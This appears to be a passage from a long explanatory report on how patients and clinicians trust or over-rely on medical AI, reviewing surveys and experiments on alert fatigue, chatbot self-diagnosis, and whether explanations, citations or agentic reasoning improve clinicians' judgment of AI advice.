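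Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from receiving too many false or irrelevant warnings. A doctor who knows that one warning in seven is right can reasonably dismiss most of them after spending a minute with each patient, whereas a fatigued doctor dismisses them without reading them. The two may override warnings at similar rates, but the fatigued doctor is likely to miss the patients whose warnings are right.

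The developer can cut false alarms by raising the threshold, but the alert will then usually miss more cases of sepsis. A less sensitive alert may still help more patients if doctors act on a larger share of its warnings. If they act on nine in ten warnings from an alert that catches 12 of the 20 patients, they will treat about 11 patients in response. If they act on only half the warnings from the alert that catches 16, they will treat eight. These figures are invented, but they show how improving an alert's sensitivity in the laboratory can make a ward less safe.

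### Answering for the result

Doctors often say that they are the ones held responsible for the decision. This is a reason to check the software's advice and to want grounds for it that a patient would understand. It is a weaker reason to prefer their own opinion, since being responsible for a diagnosis doesn't make it more accurate.

Fear of blame might also distort how doctors use advice. A radiologist who worries about being sued for missing a disease might accept the AI's warnings but ignore its reassurances. Agarwal and colleagues tested this explanation and found it fitted poorly, because radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong. But the participants knew the X-rays came from past patients, so nobody could sue them. In practice, a doctor may also have to consider how jurors would view overruling the AI.

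Concern for their reputation may also lead clinicians to reject correct advice. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine being patients while they watched a technician perform an ultrasound scan for a blood clot. Participants rated the technician as more expert when an AI system checked the scan automatically than when the technician asked it for help or worked without it. Mistakes lowered their opinion of the technician even when the AI had helped to correct the errors. Patients may therefore see a clinician who has to ask for the AI's opinion in front of them as less expert than one whose hospital runs the check automatically.

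## What makes patients trust or distrust machine advice?

The volunteers in the ultrasound experiment watched a technician at work and had to guess how much the software contributed. Most patients who encounter AI through a doctor also have to guess this, so their opinion of the machine is partly an opinion of the doctor. A patient who asks a chatbot at home can judge only the text on the screen. Many people seem wary of AI when a doctor uses it but use chatbots freely at home.

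### Doctors who advertise AI

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether people think less of a doctor who uses AI. They showed 1,276 US adults a made-up advertisement for a family doctor. One group's version did not mention AI, while the other three groups read that the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Everyone then rated the doctor on a scale from 1 to 5.

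| Average rating | No mention of AI | AI for administration | AI for diagnosis | AI for treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to make an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

Every mention of AI lowered all four ratings, but the effects were small. The largest difference in trustworthiness was about a third of a standard deviation. If the ratings follow a bell curve, there is about a 59% chance that a randomly chosen person who read nothing about AI would find the doctor more trustworthy than a randomly chosen person who read about AI for treatment. A 50% chance would mean no difference. The effect on willingness to make an appointment was somewhat larger.

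Using AI for paperwork made doctors seem less empathetic, which is odd because software that types the notes might leave more time for listening. The ratings for the three uses did not differ significantly, so participants may have reacted to the mention of AI without thinking much about the task. They may also have reacted to the advertising, since a doctor who considers AI a selling point might seem to have the wrong priorities. The study did not test this, because no group saw an advertisement that promoted other technology, such as a new ultrasound machine. The result applies best to people choosing a doctor they don't know, because a patient who has seen the same doctor for ten years has much better evidence of her competence than an advertisement.

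Reis and colleagues suggest that people may worry about privacy and costs, or fear that doctors will rely too much on AI or spend less time with patients. They did not test these explanations in their experiment.

### The fear of being treated as an average case

*Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) proposes that patients also distrust machine advice because they believe a machine treats everyone alike and will overlook what is special about their case. The paper calls this belief uniqueness neglect. In one experiment, the researchers offered students a free stress assessment. When a doctor was to make the diagnosis, 40% signed up, compared with 26% when a computer was to make it, although the students read that both were equally accurate.

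Longoni and colleagues found that people who think of themselves as unusual resisted medical AI more, as we would expect if the explanation is right. Resistance faded when the researchers described the care as tailored to the patient, or when participants chose for an average person instead of themselves. It also faded when AI only supported a doctor who made the decision.

Patients' fear of being treated as an average case is partly mistaken. A model can combine fifty laboratory values, which no doctor could do in her head, so it may treat a patient more individually than a hurried doctor would. But it can't use a fact that nobody has entered, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example, and patients often know such facts about themselves.

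Longoni and colleagues' finding about AI in a supporting role is hard to reconcile with the advertisements, which did not suggest that the doctors had given up the final decision. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) points out that other experiments conflict in the same way. Some found that people trust a doctor who uses AI as much as one who doesn't, while others found that they trust her less. Schaffernak and colleagues suspected that the effect on trust depends on what the AI does for the doctor.

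### What the software does, and when

Researchers asked 489 people in Germany to imagine themselves as the patient in four visits to an eye doctor, including an emergency with a detached retina and a check-up for glaucoma. In one version, the doctor examined images of the eye without AI. In the second, AI highlighted features in the images and the doctor made the diagnosis. In the third, the AI also suggested a diagnosis, which the doctor reviewed before deciding.

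Highlighting did not lower participants' trust in the doctor's decisions. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust averaged 5.37 with highlighting and 5.28 without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the software suggested a diagnosis, trust fell to 5.00, and participants thought the doctor less trustworthy and more likely to ignore their individual circumstances.

Many participants wrote that they feared the doctor would simply adopt the software's answer. One imagined a stressed doctor passing on a wrong recommendation to get through the day's work. Something close to this happened in some of the experiments on automation bias. Several participants proposed that the doctor should reach a conclusion before looking at the software's answer.

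Schaffernak and colleagues tested that proposal in a second experiment with 570 people. The published estimates give these averages for trust in the doctor's decisions:

| | Doctor looks at the images and the AI output together | Doctor judges the images first |
|---|---|---|
| **Software highlights features** | 5.51 | 5.54 |
| **Software also suggests a diagnosis** | 4.87 | 5.36 |

When the software suggested a diagnosis, trust fell by 0.64 points if the doctor saw everything at once, but by only 0.18 if she had already formed an opinion. The fear of being treated as an average case also rose less when the doctor had formed an opinion first. So people may not mind software analysing their eyes as long as a doctor considers their case before the software suggests a diagnosis.

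The participants were about 25 years old on average, mostly women and often students, and none of them was losing their sight. They were also more attentive than many patients would be. Schaffernak and colleagues excluded 95 of the 625 people who answered the first survey because they could not correctly say how the doctor had used AI. When inattentive readers were included in the first experiment, the effect on the fear of being treated as an average case was no longer significant. A worried patient who hears one sentence about the software may not notice which kind it is.

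Lower trust did not always make people less willing to follow the doctor's advice. In the first experiment, participants were about equally willing whether or not the software had suggested the diagnosis. In the second, they were less willing when it had.

The order that patients prefer may also have a drawback. The German dermatologists who judged each skin lesion before seeing the AI's rating seldom adopted its answers, whether wrong or right. If eye doctors behaved the same way, patients would have more trust in a procedure that made less use of the software.

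### When the doctor and the software disagree

The stories about eye doctors left out whether the software had agreed with the doctor. *In online experiment, AI disagreement increased perceived laziness and uncertainty* (Shannon, 2026) describes an experiment in which people had a stress-management session with a doctor simulated by an LLM. When AI disagreed with this doctor, participants saw the doctor as lazier and felt more uncertain.

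People say they want a doctor who thinks independently, but they may think less of her when they see her disagree with the software. Some disagreement is inevitable if she is doing her job, because a doctor who always agreed with the software would add nothing to it. She could explain why she is overruling it, for instance by pointing to an old scar on the scan, but the experiment doesn't show whether that would help. The experiment also used a simulated doctor, who is a poor stand-in for one the patient has met, and a session about stress, which is very different from a decision about surgery.

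Doctors who worry about their reputation have some reason not to tell patients when they disagree with a machine's advice. Their silence would spare patients some uncertainty, but it would also hide a second opinion that contradicted the doctor's.

### Trust that carries over from people to software

Patients can judge the people who use a program even when they can't judge the program itself. *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* (Berger, Håland and Solbjør, 2025) reports interviews with 18 Norwegian men, aged 59 to 79, after AI software had helped to diagnose their prostate cancer. Most research of this kind instead asks people to imagine being patients.

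The men mostly based their trust on earlier treatment. One of them, Benjamin, listed a hernia operation, a new knee joint and shoulder treatment, each at a different hospital, and said the staff at his current hospital were very skilful too. None of his examples involved software. The men accepted the AI because people they already trusted had explained it and vouched for it. They still wanted a human to check the result, and they forgave a doctor's mistakes more readily than a machine's.

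Giddens' idea of access points fits these interviews well, because the men met an expert system through its staff and judged it by them. However, all the men had low-risk cancers and had agreed to the use of AI in their diagnosis. The tool also came from the university that employed the interviewers. Men who had refused the software, or whose cancer it had missed, might have answered differently.

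*Consumer Perspectives on Trust in and Benefits of Artificial Intelligence* (Duong, Plage and colleagues, 2026) reports what patients in Queensland, Australia, said in two workshops with 34 people. One participant would "just listen" to a diagnosis based on AI if it came from the doctor. Another might trust an AI project more if a health professional they knew vouched that it was genuine. Participants cared more about their relationship with staff when discussing long-term care, and more about the system's speed and reliability when discussing short-term care. That seems sensible, since a person with diabetes may see the same clinic for decades, while someone with a sudden infection mostly wants the right drug quickly.

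Surveys suggest that this carry-over is common. Nong and Platt surveyed a nationally representative sample of US adults in the summer of 2023, and the University of Michigan's Institute for Healthcare Policy & Innovation summarized the results in *Adults don't trust health care to use AI responsibly and without harm*. About two-thirds (65.8%) had low trust in their health care system to use AI responsibly, and 57.7% had low trust in it to make sure that an AI tool would not harm them. People who trusted their health care system more overall were more likely to believe that it would protect them. Knowing more about AI made no difference, perhaps because patients can't judge from that knowledge whether a particular hospital will use AI responsibly.

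In Saudi Arabia, *Determinants of Trust in Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Health-Related Decision-Making* (2026) found that people with better relationships with their doctors also trusted AI more. Satisfaction with care explained part of this link. Both surveys questioned people only once, so they can't rule out that some people are just more trusting in general.

Distrust should carry over as well. A patient whom doctors have dismissed because of her race or accent has little reason to expect better from the same hospital's software, so she may distrust it before she knows anything about it. She may even expect it to treat her worse, because a program trained on old records can repeat old neglect. The Norwegian interviews can't test this, because the men described good earlier care. Nong and Platt found that women were less likely than men to trust their health care system to use AI responsibly.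 This fits the idea but could have other explanations.

A public hospital system in San Francisco that treats many poor patients was a better place to look for such distrust. Phelps, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools*, expected its patients to have distinct concerns, but the 313 respondents largely wanted the same things as everyone else. About 64% would trust AI recommendations given to their doctors, 82% wanted clinicians to oversee the software, and 92% wanted to know when it was used in their care. But only 5% of the patients who received the survey completed it, and Hispanic patients were underrepresented. People who distrust a hospital probably ignore its surveys, so the results may leave out the most distrustful patients.

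When patients trust a program because they trust the surgeon who uses it, that trust doesn't protect them from poor software. If an update makes the program worse, they will trust it as much as before unless the surgeon notices and tells them.

### Two surveys that seem to conflict

Two American surveys published in autumn 2026 seem to conflict on whether people accept AI in their care. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which more than half of US adults were comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis and treatment. But *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which only about a quarter of respondents were comfortable with health care providers using AI.

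The answers suggest that people are more comfortable with AI that makes decisions than with AI that a doctor uses, even though the first has a larger role. This is probably because the Gallup result applied only if a clinician could review and override the decisions. The other question mentioned a provider using AI, and respondents had to imagine what the provider would do with it. Some may have pictured a doctor reading a diagnosis off a screen.

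The Pew Research Center's survey of June 2026 supports this explanation, because the same people answered differently worded questions. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026) reports that they were generally open to AI for tasks ranging from scheduling to diagnosis but wanted a human to review its work. Yet according to *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), 60% would feel uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment, a wording that suggests the provider has stopped checking the AI's work.

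The answer options also affect survey results. About a quarter of Handler and colleagues' respondents were comfortable with their provider using AI, nearly a third were neutral, and roughly four in ten were uncomfortable. Without a neutral option, the neutral respondents would have had to pick a side. If half of them had chosen comfort, the comfortable share would have been about 40%.

For a complex diagnosis, 62.8% of the 524 Americans surveyed in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* (Kirchberger, 2026) would put the most trust in a doctor who used no AI. This is a measure of preference, so someone can choose that answer and still be comfortable with AI under supervision.

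| Survey | What the question said about AI | What it said about the clinician | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, in Vaidya | It makes decisions on diagnosis and treatment | Can review and override them | More than half comfortable |
| Handler and colleagues | Providers use it | Nothing further | About a quarter comfortable, nearly a third neutral |
| Pew, June 2026 | The provider relies on it for diagnosis and treatment | Relies on it | 60% uncomfortable |
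| Phelps and colleagues | It gives recommendations in specific cases, such as early sepsis | Receives the recommendations | About 64% would trust them |
| Kirchberger | It confirms the doctor's diagnosis, makes the first diagnosis or plays no part | Works alone, goes first or checks the AI | 26.7% most trusted AI as a second opinion, 7.8% AI first and 62.8% no AI |

The samples also differ. Kirchberger used a commercial panel in which two-thirds of respondents were men and many had high incomes, so its percentages are less reliable than Gallup's or Pew's. But the clinician's role alone explains most of the pattern in the table.

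People also choose differently when they have to weigh one advantage against another. In a study described in Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026), the presence of a clinician made participants 18.4% more likely to choose a visit with AI. But the AI's accuracy influenced them more than anything else, including regulatory approval. Questions about comfort usually leave out accuracy, though most patients would care about it.

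Doctors can override the software's wrong answers only if they notice that they are wrong, and in several experiments they often did not. Patients seem to suspect this. In Kirchberger's survey, 81.1% were very or extremely concerned that future doctors would rely too much on AI without questioning it. The comfort in the Gallup result depends on supervision, so it could disappear quickly if the public learned that the supervision was poor. The power to override the software is therefore not enough for a hospital to treat that result as permission to go ahead.

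### Who is still undecided?

Views of medical AI among Handler and colleagues' respondents differed more clearly by experience with AI and education than by politics, insurance or health. Of the people who had used AI for their own health care, 36.6% had high trust in it to read scans and laboratory tests, compared with 10.4% of everyone else. College graduates were about three times as likely as people without a high school diploma to favour doctors getting second opinions from AI (46.3% versus 14.6%).

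The survey can't show whether trying AI leads people to trust it, because people who already liked AI were probably the first to try it. The trend over time also gives little support to the idea that use builds trust. Lindell's *Patients Are Becoming Less Open to AI in Healthcare* reports two polls by Ohio State University's medical centre, in which the share of adults open to AI in their own care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026. Chatbots spread rapidly over those two years, so wider use evidently did not make the public as a whole more open to AI in their care.

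### Alone with a chatbot

The 2026 Ohio State poll also found that 51% of adults had used AI to help make important health decisions without consulting a medical professional.

Other estimates of use are lower, mainly because the questions differ. In the Pew survey, about a third of US adults used chatbots for at least one health purpose. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), based on a Gallup survey from late 2025, reports that one in four had ever used AI for health information or advice. In another Gallup report, covered by TechTarget, 16% of adults turned to chatbots for medical information and nearly three-quarters turned to doctors. For most people, then, chatbots have not replaced doctors. More than half of the AI users in the West Health survey consulted it before or after seeing a doctor.

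Some people who used AI for health information had little choice. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports that among those who had done so in the past month, 27% did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% could not afford one.

Reliance on AI health advice can be common even where trust in it is low. According to Digital Health Insights, 48% of users in a Pew survey found AI tools convenient, but only 18% found the information highly accurate. In the West Health survey, 4% strongly trusted health advice from AI and 29% somewhat trusted it. Someone with a rash late at night, for example, may follow a chatbot's advice despite doubting it because they would otherwise lie awake.

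Patients may also find it less stressful to talk to a machine. *Perceptions of simulated artificial intelligence in medical consultations* (2026) compared simulated consultations with human doctors, in person or by video, to consultations with what participants believed was an AI chatbot or avatar. The human doctors caused more stress. Participants found the chatbot about as credible as the doctors, and the avatar less credible. But those who had used the chatbot remembered less when they answered closed questions about what they had learned.

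### Can people tell a good answer from a bad one?

A low opinion of chatbots in general would protect people if it made them sceptical of particular answers. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested this in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* by giving 300 participants answers to medical questions. Doctors on an online health platform had written some of the answers, and an LLM had written the rest. Physicians had sorted the LLM's answers into accurate and inaccurate.

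Participants could hardly tell which answers came from a doctor. They rated the LLM's accurate answers highest and found its inaccurate answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors'. Many also said they would follow the inaccurate advice, some of which was potentially harmful or would have led them to seek unnecessary care.

The experiment used an early LLM, and today's models make fewer such mistakes. But it was mainly about how readers judge answers, and they relied on how complete and well written the answers seemed. A newer model's better prose would not help them spot the mistakes that remain.

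People's opinions of medical advice depend partly on who they think wrote it, so they can dislike the idea of advice from AI and still like the advice itself. *Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery* compares two earlier studies of medical answers. Readers gave AI and doctors similar ratings when they did not know the source. When the same answers carried different labels, readers rated those labelled as a doctor's higher.

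Participants in Shekar and colleagues' study only read answers, but real users also have to ask the questions. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested the whole conversation in a randomised experiment. They gave 1,298 people in Britain short descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The rest used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

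When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the LLMs, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, both no better than the results of people without an LLM.

In the conversations, many people typed in only part of what they knew, perhaps because they couldn't tell which details mattered. A doctor would have asked about the rest. The models tended to suggest several conditions, some right and some wrong, and users did not reliably pick the right one. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain in similar terms, but one was told it was an emergency and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

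Trusting the LLM more would have helped some of these participants and harmed others. Someone who saw the right diagnosis in the conversation and ignored it relied on the LLM too little, but the person in the dark room would have relied on it too much. None of the participants was really ill, and a frightened person might describe their own symptoms more fully than a fictional character's. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But Bean and colleagues found that neither medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how real people would do, so only a new test with people could show whether newer models help them more.

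### Taking the answer to a doctor

Many users later see a doctor, and the chatbot's answer affects how much they trust that doctor. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) found that most of the patients interviewed trusted their doctors as much as before or more. One had stomach pain and suspected a virus that was in the news. The chatbot and the doctor both attributed the pain to recent meals, and the patient believed the doctor more readily because the two agreed. Others used a chatbot to put a doctor's hurried explanation into plain language, which helped them understand the doctor's reasoning.

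*Patients using AI trust their doctors more* (Yesil, 2026) reports evidence from 48 interviews and a survey of 546 people in China. The survey shows only that these attitudes are correlated. It also measured patients' opinions of the chatbot rather than its accuracy. Patients will be just as reassured when the doctor and chatbot make the same mistake as when both are right.

Doctors may welcome such conversations more than people expect. In Kirchberger's survey, 58.2% of respondents said their doctor had reacted positively when they brought up information from AI, and fewer than one in ten described a dismissive or defensive reaction. But the question assumed that such a conversation had taken place, and all 524 respondents answered it, so some were probably guessing.

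The general public is more pessimistic. In the Pew survey, 47% thought AI would worsen relations between patients and doctors, and only 10% thought it would improve them.

### Why distrust the doctor's AI and follow a chatbot?

In the Ohio State poll, 42% were open to AI in their care, while 51% had used it for important health decisions without a professional. Those who used AI this way may largely be different people from those who weren't open to it, so these figures alone don't show that many people contradict themselves. The share who used it without being open to it in their care could be as low as 9% of adults, if everyone who was open to it had also used it this way. The true share could be much larger, but Handler and colleagues' finding that users of AI have a better opinion of it suggests a number towards the lower end. The poll was fairly small, with 1,007 people and a margin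 of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to HealthDay's *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care* (2026).

Some people welcome a chatbot's medical advice at home but resist AI in the clinic, and they may have good reasons, because they compare each with a different alternative. At home, the alternative is often a search engine or a week's wait, so even mediocre advice seems like an improvement. In the clinic, patients have come for a doctor's attention and may suspect that the software is there to replace some of it. They can therefore object to a tool as a substitute for a doctor's attention even if they would welcome the same answer from it as an extra source of advice at home.

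People also have more control over a chatbot than over AI used in their care. A chatbot's user decides when to ask, what to reveal and whether to act on the answer, and can stop using it without offending anyone. But 53% of US adults feel they have little or no control over the use of AI in their care (Gleeson, 2026, *53% of US adults feel they have no say*). In Luhmann's terms, the person at home can trust because they have alternatives, while the patient in the clinic may only be able to depend. Chatbot users also already know they are using AI, whereas patients may need to be told. Pew also found that 72% consider it extremely or very important for a provider to tell them about AI (Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*).

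Patients probably worry less about being treated as an average case when the advice comes from a chatbot than when it comes from hospital software. A chatbot's advice seems personal because it responds to the patient's own words and mentions details such as her sore knee or her holiday in Spain. Hospital software may use far more information about her, including years of test results, but she doesn't see it being used. If Longoni and colleagues were right that tailored care overcomes resistance, patients should be more willing to accept the chatbot's advice, even when it uses less information about them.

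People may judge the doctor's motives as well as the machine's accuracy. A doctor who consults AI might be careful, or might be tired and looking for a shortcut, and the patient can't easily tell which. Someone who asks a chatbot knows their own motives. None of the surveys or experiments described here gave the same people the same advice both from a doctor who had used AI and from their own chatbot, so we don't know how much each of these reasons matters.

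Whatever the main reason, this caution is poorly matched to the danger, because people seem most wary of AI when a trained person has at least some chance of catching its mistakes.

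## Do explanations, certainty ratings and training improve reliance?

A clinician who reviews a machine's advice protects patients only if she can tell correct advice from incorrect advice. If she just becomes more suspicious, she may reject both. A remedy therefore has to reduce overreliance without increasing underreliance, and few studies can show whether it does. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found only five studies that measured clinicians' performance, attitudes and decisions together.

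*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides the remedies by their aim. Some, such as a forced pause, push users to consider the evidence for themselves. Others, such as explanations, are meant to help users better understand how the system works and how reliable it is.

### Explanations

An explanation should give the doctor something to check. If software diagnoses pneumonia and highlights the part of the X-ray that led to the diagnosis, a doctor who sees a shoulder blade highlighted knows that something has gone wrong. Regulators' guidance called for such explanations before anyone had established that they worked.

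Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested explanations with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. They judged two cases alone and six with AI predictions, which in three cases came from models the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the participants also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

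Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations. Explanations therefore reduced the loss by about two points, but this could easily be chance, since the confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The trial doesn't rule out a useful effect but gives no good reason to expect one.

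Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the explanations for the biased models highlighted areas unrelated to the patient's condition, and that the team had expected participants to notice. Perhaps many of them didn't know how to read these images, since hospital physicians are not radiologists. But specialists haven't gained much from highlighting either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and only to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the predictions.

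LLMs can give explanations in words, which doctors find easier to follow than a coloured patch. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave each of 101 American radiologists 20 cases, all with a scan and a short description. One group worked without an LLM. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

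Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning did best, with accuracy 12.2 points above the group without an LLM and 7.2 points above those who saw the plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists to recognise GPT-4's mistakes. Their figures for wrong advice don't support this very well:

| Form of the advice | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
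|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| List of five | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong advice from GPT-4 about as often when it gave its full reasoning as when it gave only a diagnosis. They followed right advice somewhat more often with the reasoning, which therefore seems to have reduced underreliance but not overreliance. Part of the reasoning group's advantage also came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. Some advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

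The result for the lists is more surprising, because medical schools teach doctors to draw up such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so readers don't look for a sixth. Another possible explanation is that the list's first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases, compared with four for the step-by-step version, and the additional cases may have been ones that mislead people anyway.

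### Why a good reason can support a bad answer

People judge an answer by its explanation, accepting it if the reasons are good and rejecting it if they are poor. This works only if wrong answers tend to come with worse reasons than right ones, but an LLM can write a fluent justification for either.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured how physicians respond when an AI justifies its answers with citations. They built CORA, a system that searches medical guidelines and a textbook and answers with links to the passages it used. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw CORA's answers, rated whether each cited passage supported the answer, and could change their own answers.

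Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Whether they changed their minds depended heavily on what they thought of the citations:

| When physician and CORA disagreed | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | None seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right: physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

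Physicians who found the citations convincing were much more likely to accept the advice, whether it was good or bad. No cited passage can really have supported a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues think physicians were misled by passages that discussed the right disease or drug but did not contain the disputed fact.

Three physicians rated the citations for 192 of the questions. Based on the published percentages, at least one citation looked supportive to the majority for 143 of CORA's 168 right answers (85%) and 11 of its 24 wrong ones (46%). Right answers were therefore about 1.9 times as likely as wrong ones to have a citation that looked supportive (the likelihood ratio). A physician who thought CORA's answer had an even chance of being right should have raised that estimate to about 65% on seeing such a citation, or lowered it to about 22% if no citation looked supportive. Citations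 that seem to support an answer are thus only a weak reason to believe it, though the lack of any is a fairly good reason for doubt.

The finding about wrong advice is based on 48 decisions, and the researchers did not vary the citations. The physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have rated the sources highly because the answer had already persuaded them. Everyone also saw each question twice, which might have raised accuracy even without AI. Chanda and colleagues want an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with sources that support them, contradict them or only mention the same subject.

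Experiments outside medicine suggest that the effect of an explanation depends on whether readers can check its reasons. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered law school admission questions with help from an LLM. When they saw its explanation as well as its answer, the share of right answers they agreed with rose from 62.5% to 89.2%, and the share of wrong answers they recovered from rose from 27.5% to 47.5%. Such questions usually contain everything needed to check an argument about them, whereas a doctor may have to take the facts in a medical explanation on trust. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), by contrast, persuasive explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

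Medical expertise offers some protection against overreliance. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites experiments by Xu and colleagues on skin diagnosis, in which LLM explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better. Time pressure probably matters too. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found overreliance in three of 11 studies of calibrated trust, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or clinicians were in a hurry.

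### Watching the software work

An explanation written after the fact may have little to do with how the software reached its answer. Agentic AI, which works through a problem in steps and uses tools such as a literature search or a clinical calculator, can show some of the steps it took. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a young woman with palpitations and badly controlled asthma. The system proposed adenosine, the usual first drug, then checked her history, looked up a guideline, found that adenosine is dangerous in asthma and changed its recommendation to verapamil. A doctor could open the guideline and confirm this in a minute.

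For each of 315 cases with images, three physicians ranked answers from OpenAI's o3 with its tools, o3 without them, and the older GPT-4o by how willing they would be to adopt each answer. They also compared the reasoning of the two o3 versions and preferred the version with tools in 84% of cases.

Yan and colleagues report 23.9% overreliance and 4.6% aversion for o3 with tools. These are not percentages of all 315 cases. The model was right in 34.9% of them, or about 110, which leaves about 205 wrong answers, and each percentage has its own denominator:

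| | o3 with tools | o3 without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that physicians ranked first ("overreliance") | 49 of about 205 (24%) | 67 of about 245 (27%) |
| Right answers that they did not rank first ("aversion") | 5 of about 110 (5%) | 37 of about 70 (53%) |

The difference in overreliance is small enough to be due to chance. Yan and colleagues found a significant improvement only when they combined the two kinds of error, and nearly all of that improvement comes from the second row.

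That row is hard to interpret because the physicians had to rank one answer first. If both versions of o3 gave the right drug, only one could come first, and the other counted as a case of aversion even if the physician would happily have prescribed the drug it recommended. If all three answers were wrong, one still had to come first. The rankings show which answer the physicians liked best, but not how often they would have followed wrong advice, and nobody in the study treated a patient.

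In 45% of the cases where the physicians preferred the agentic reasoning, its main attraction was that it cited literature and guidelines. Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that doctors should be careful here. The physicians preferred the agentic reasoning in 265 cases, although it led to a right answer in only about 110, so at least 155 of the preferred chains of reasoning ended in a wrong one. When they disliked the reasoning, their most common complaint was that it went round in circles and took too long to read. The study used a model from 2025, and Yan and colleagues say that newer models hide more of their reasoning steps from the user.

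A more interactive design lets clinicians explore the data behind a prediction. Zhu, Sui and colleagues tested one with 16 clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics (*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, 2026). The tool plots a patient's risk over successive visits, lists the measurements that contributed most, and adds a short LLM-written summary. Clinicians can click on a measurement to see its history, for instance to check whether a falling albumin level explains a rise in risk.

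The clinicians found the work less demanding with the copilot and felt more confident. They got 29 of 40 decisions right with it (72.5%) and 25 of 40 without it (62.5%), but that is a difference of only four decisions among eight people. With the copilot, senior clinicians improved from 14 right answers out of 25 to 20, while the three juniors fell from 11 out of 15 to 9. Neither group's change was statistically significant.

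Screen recordings of 12 participants may explain the difference. Senior clinicians inspected individual points on the risk curve more often, compared more of the evidence, and took slightly longer with the copilot than without it. Juniors explored less and finished about a third faster. A tool that makes checking easier may mostly help people who would have checked anyway, but three juniors are far too few to establish this. The study also didn't separate cases where the copilot was right from cases where it was wrong, so it can't show how reliance changed in either.

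### Certainty ratings

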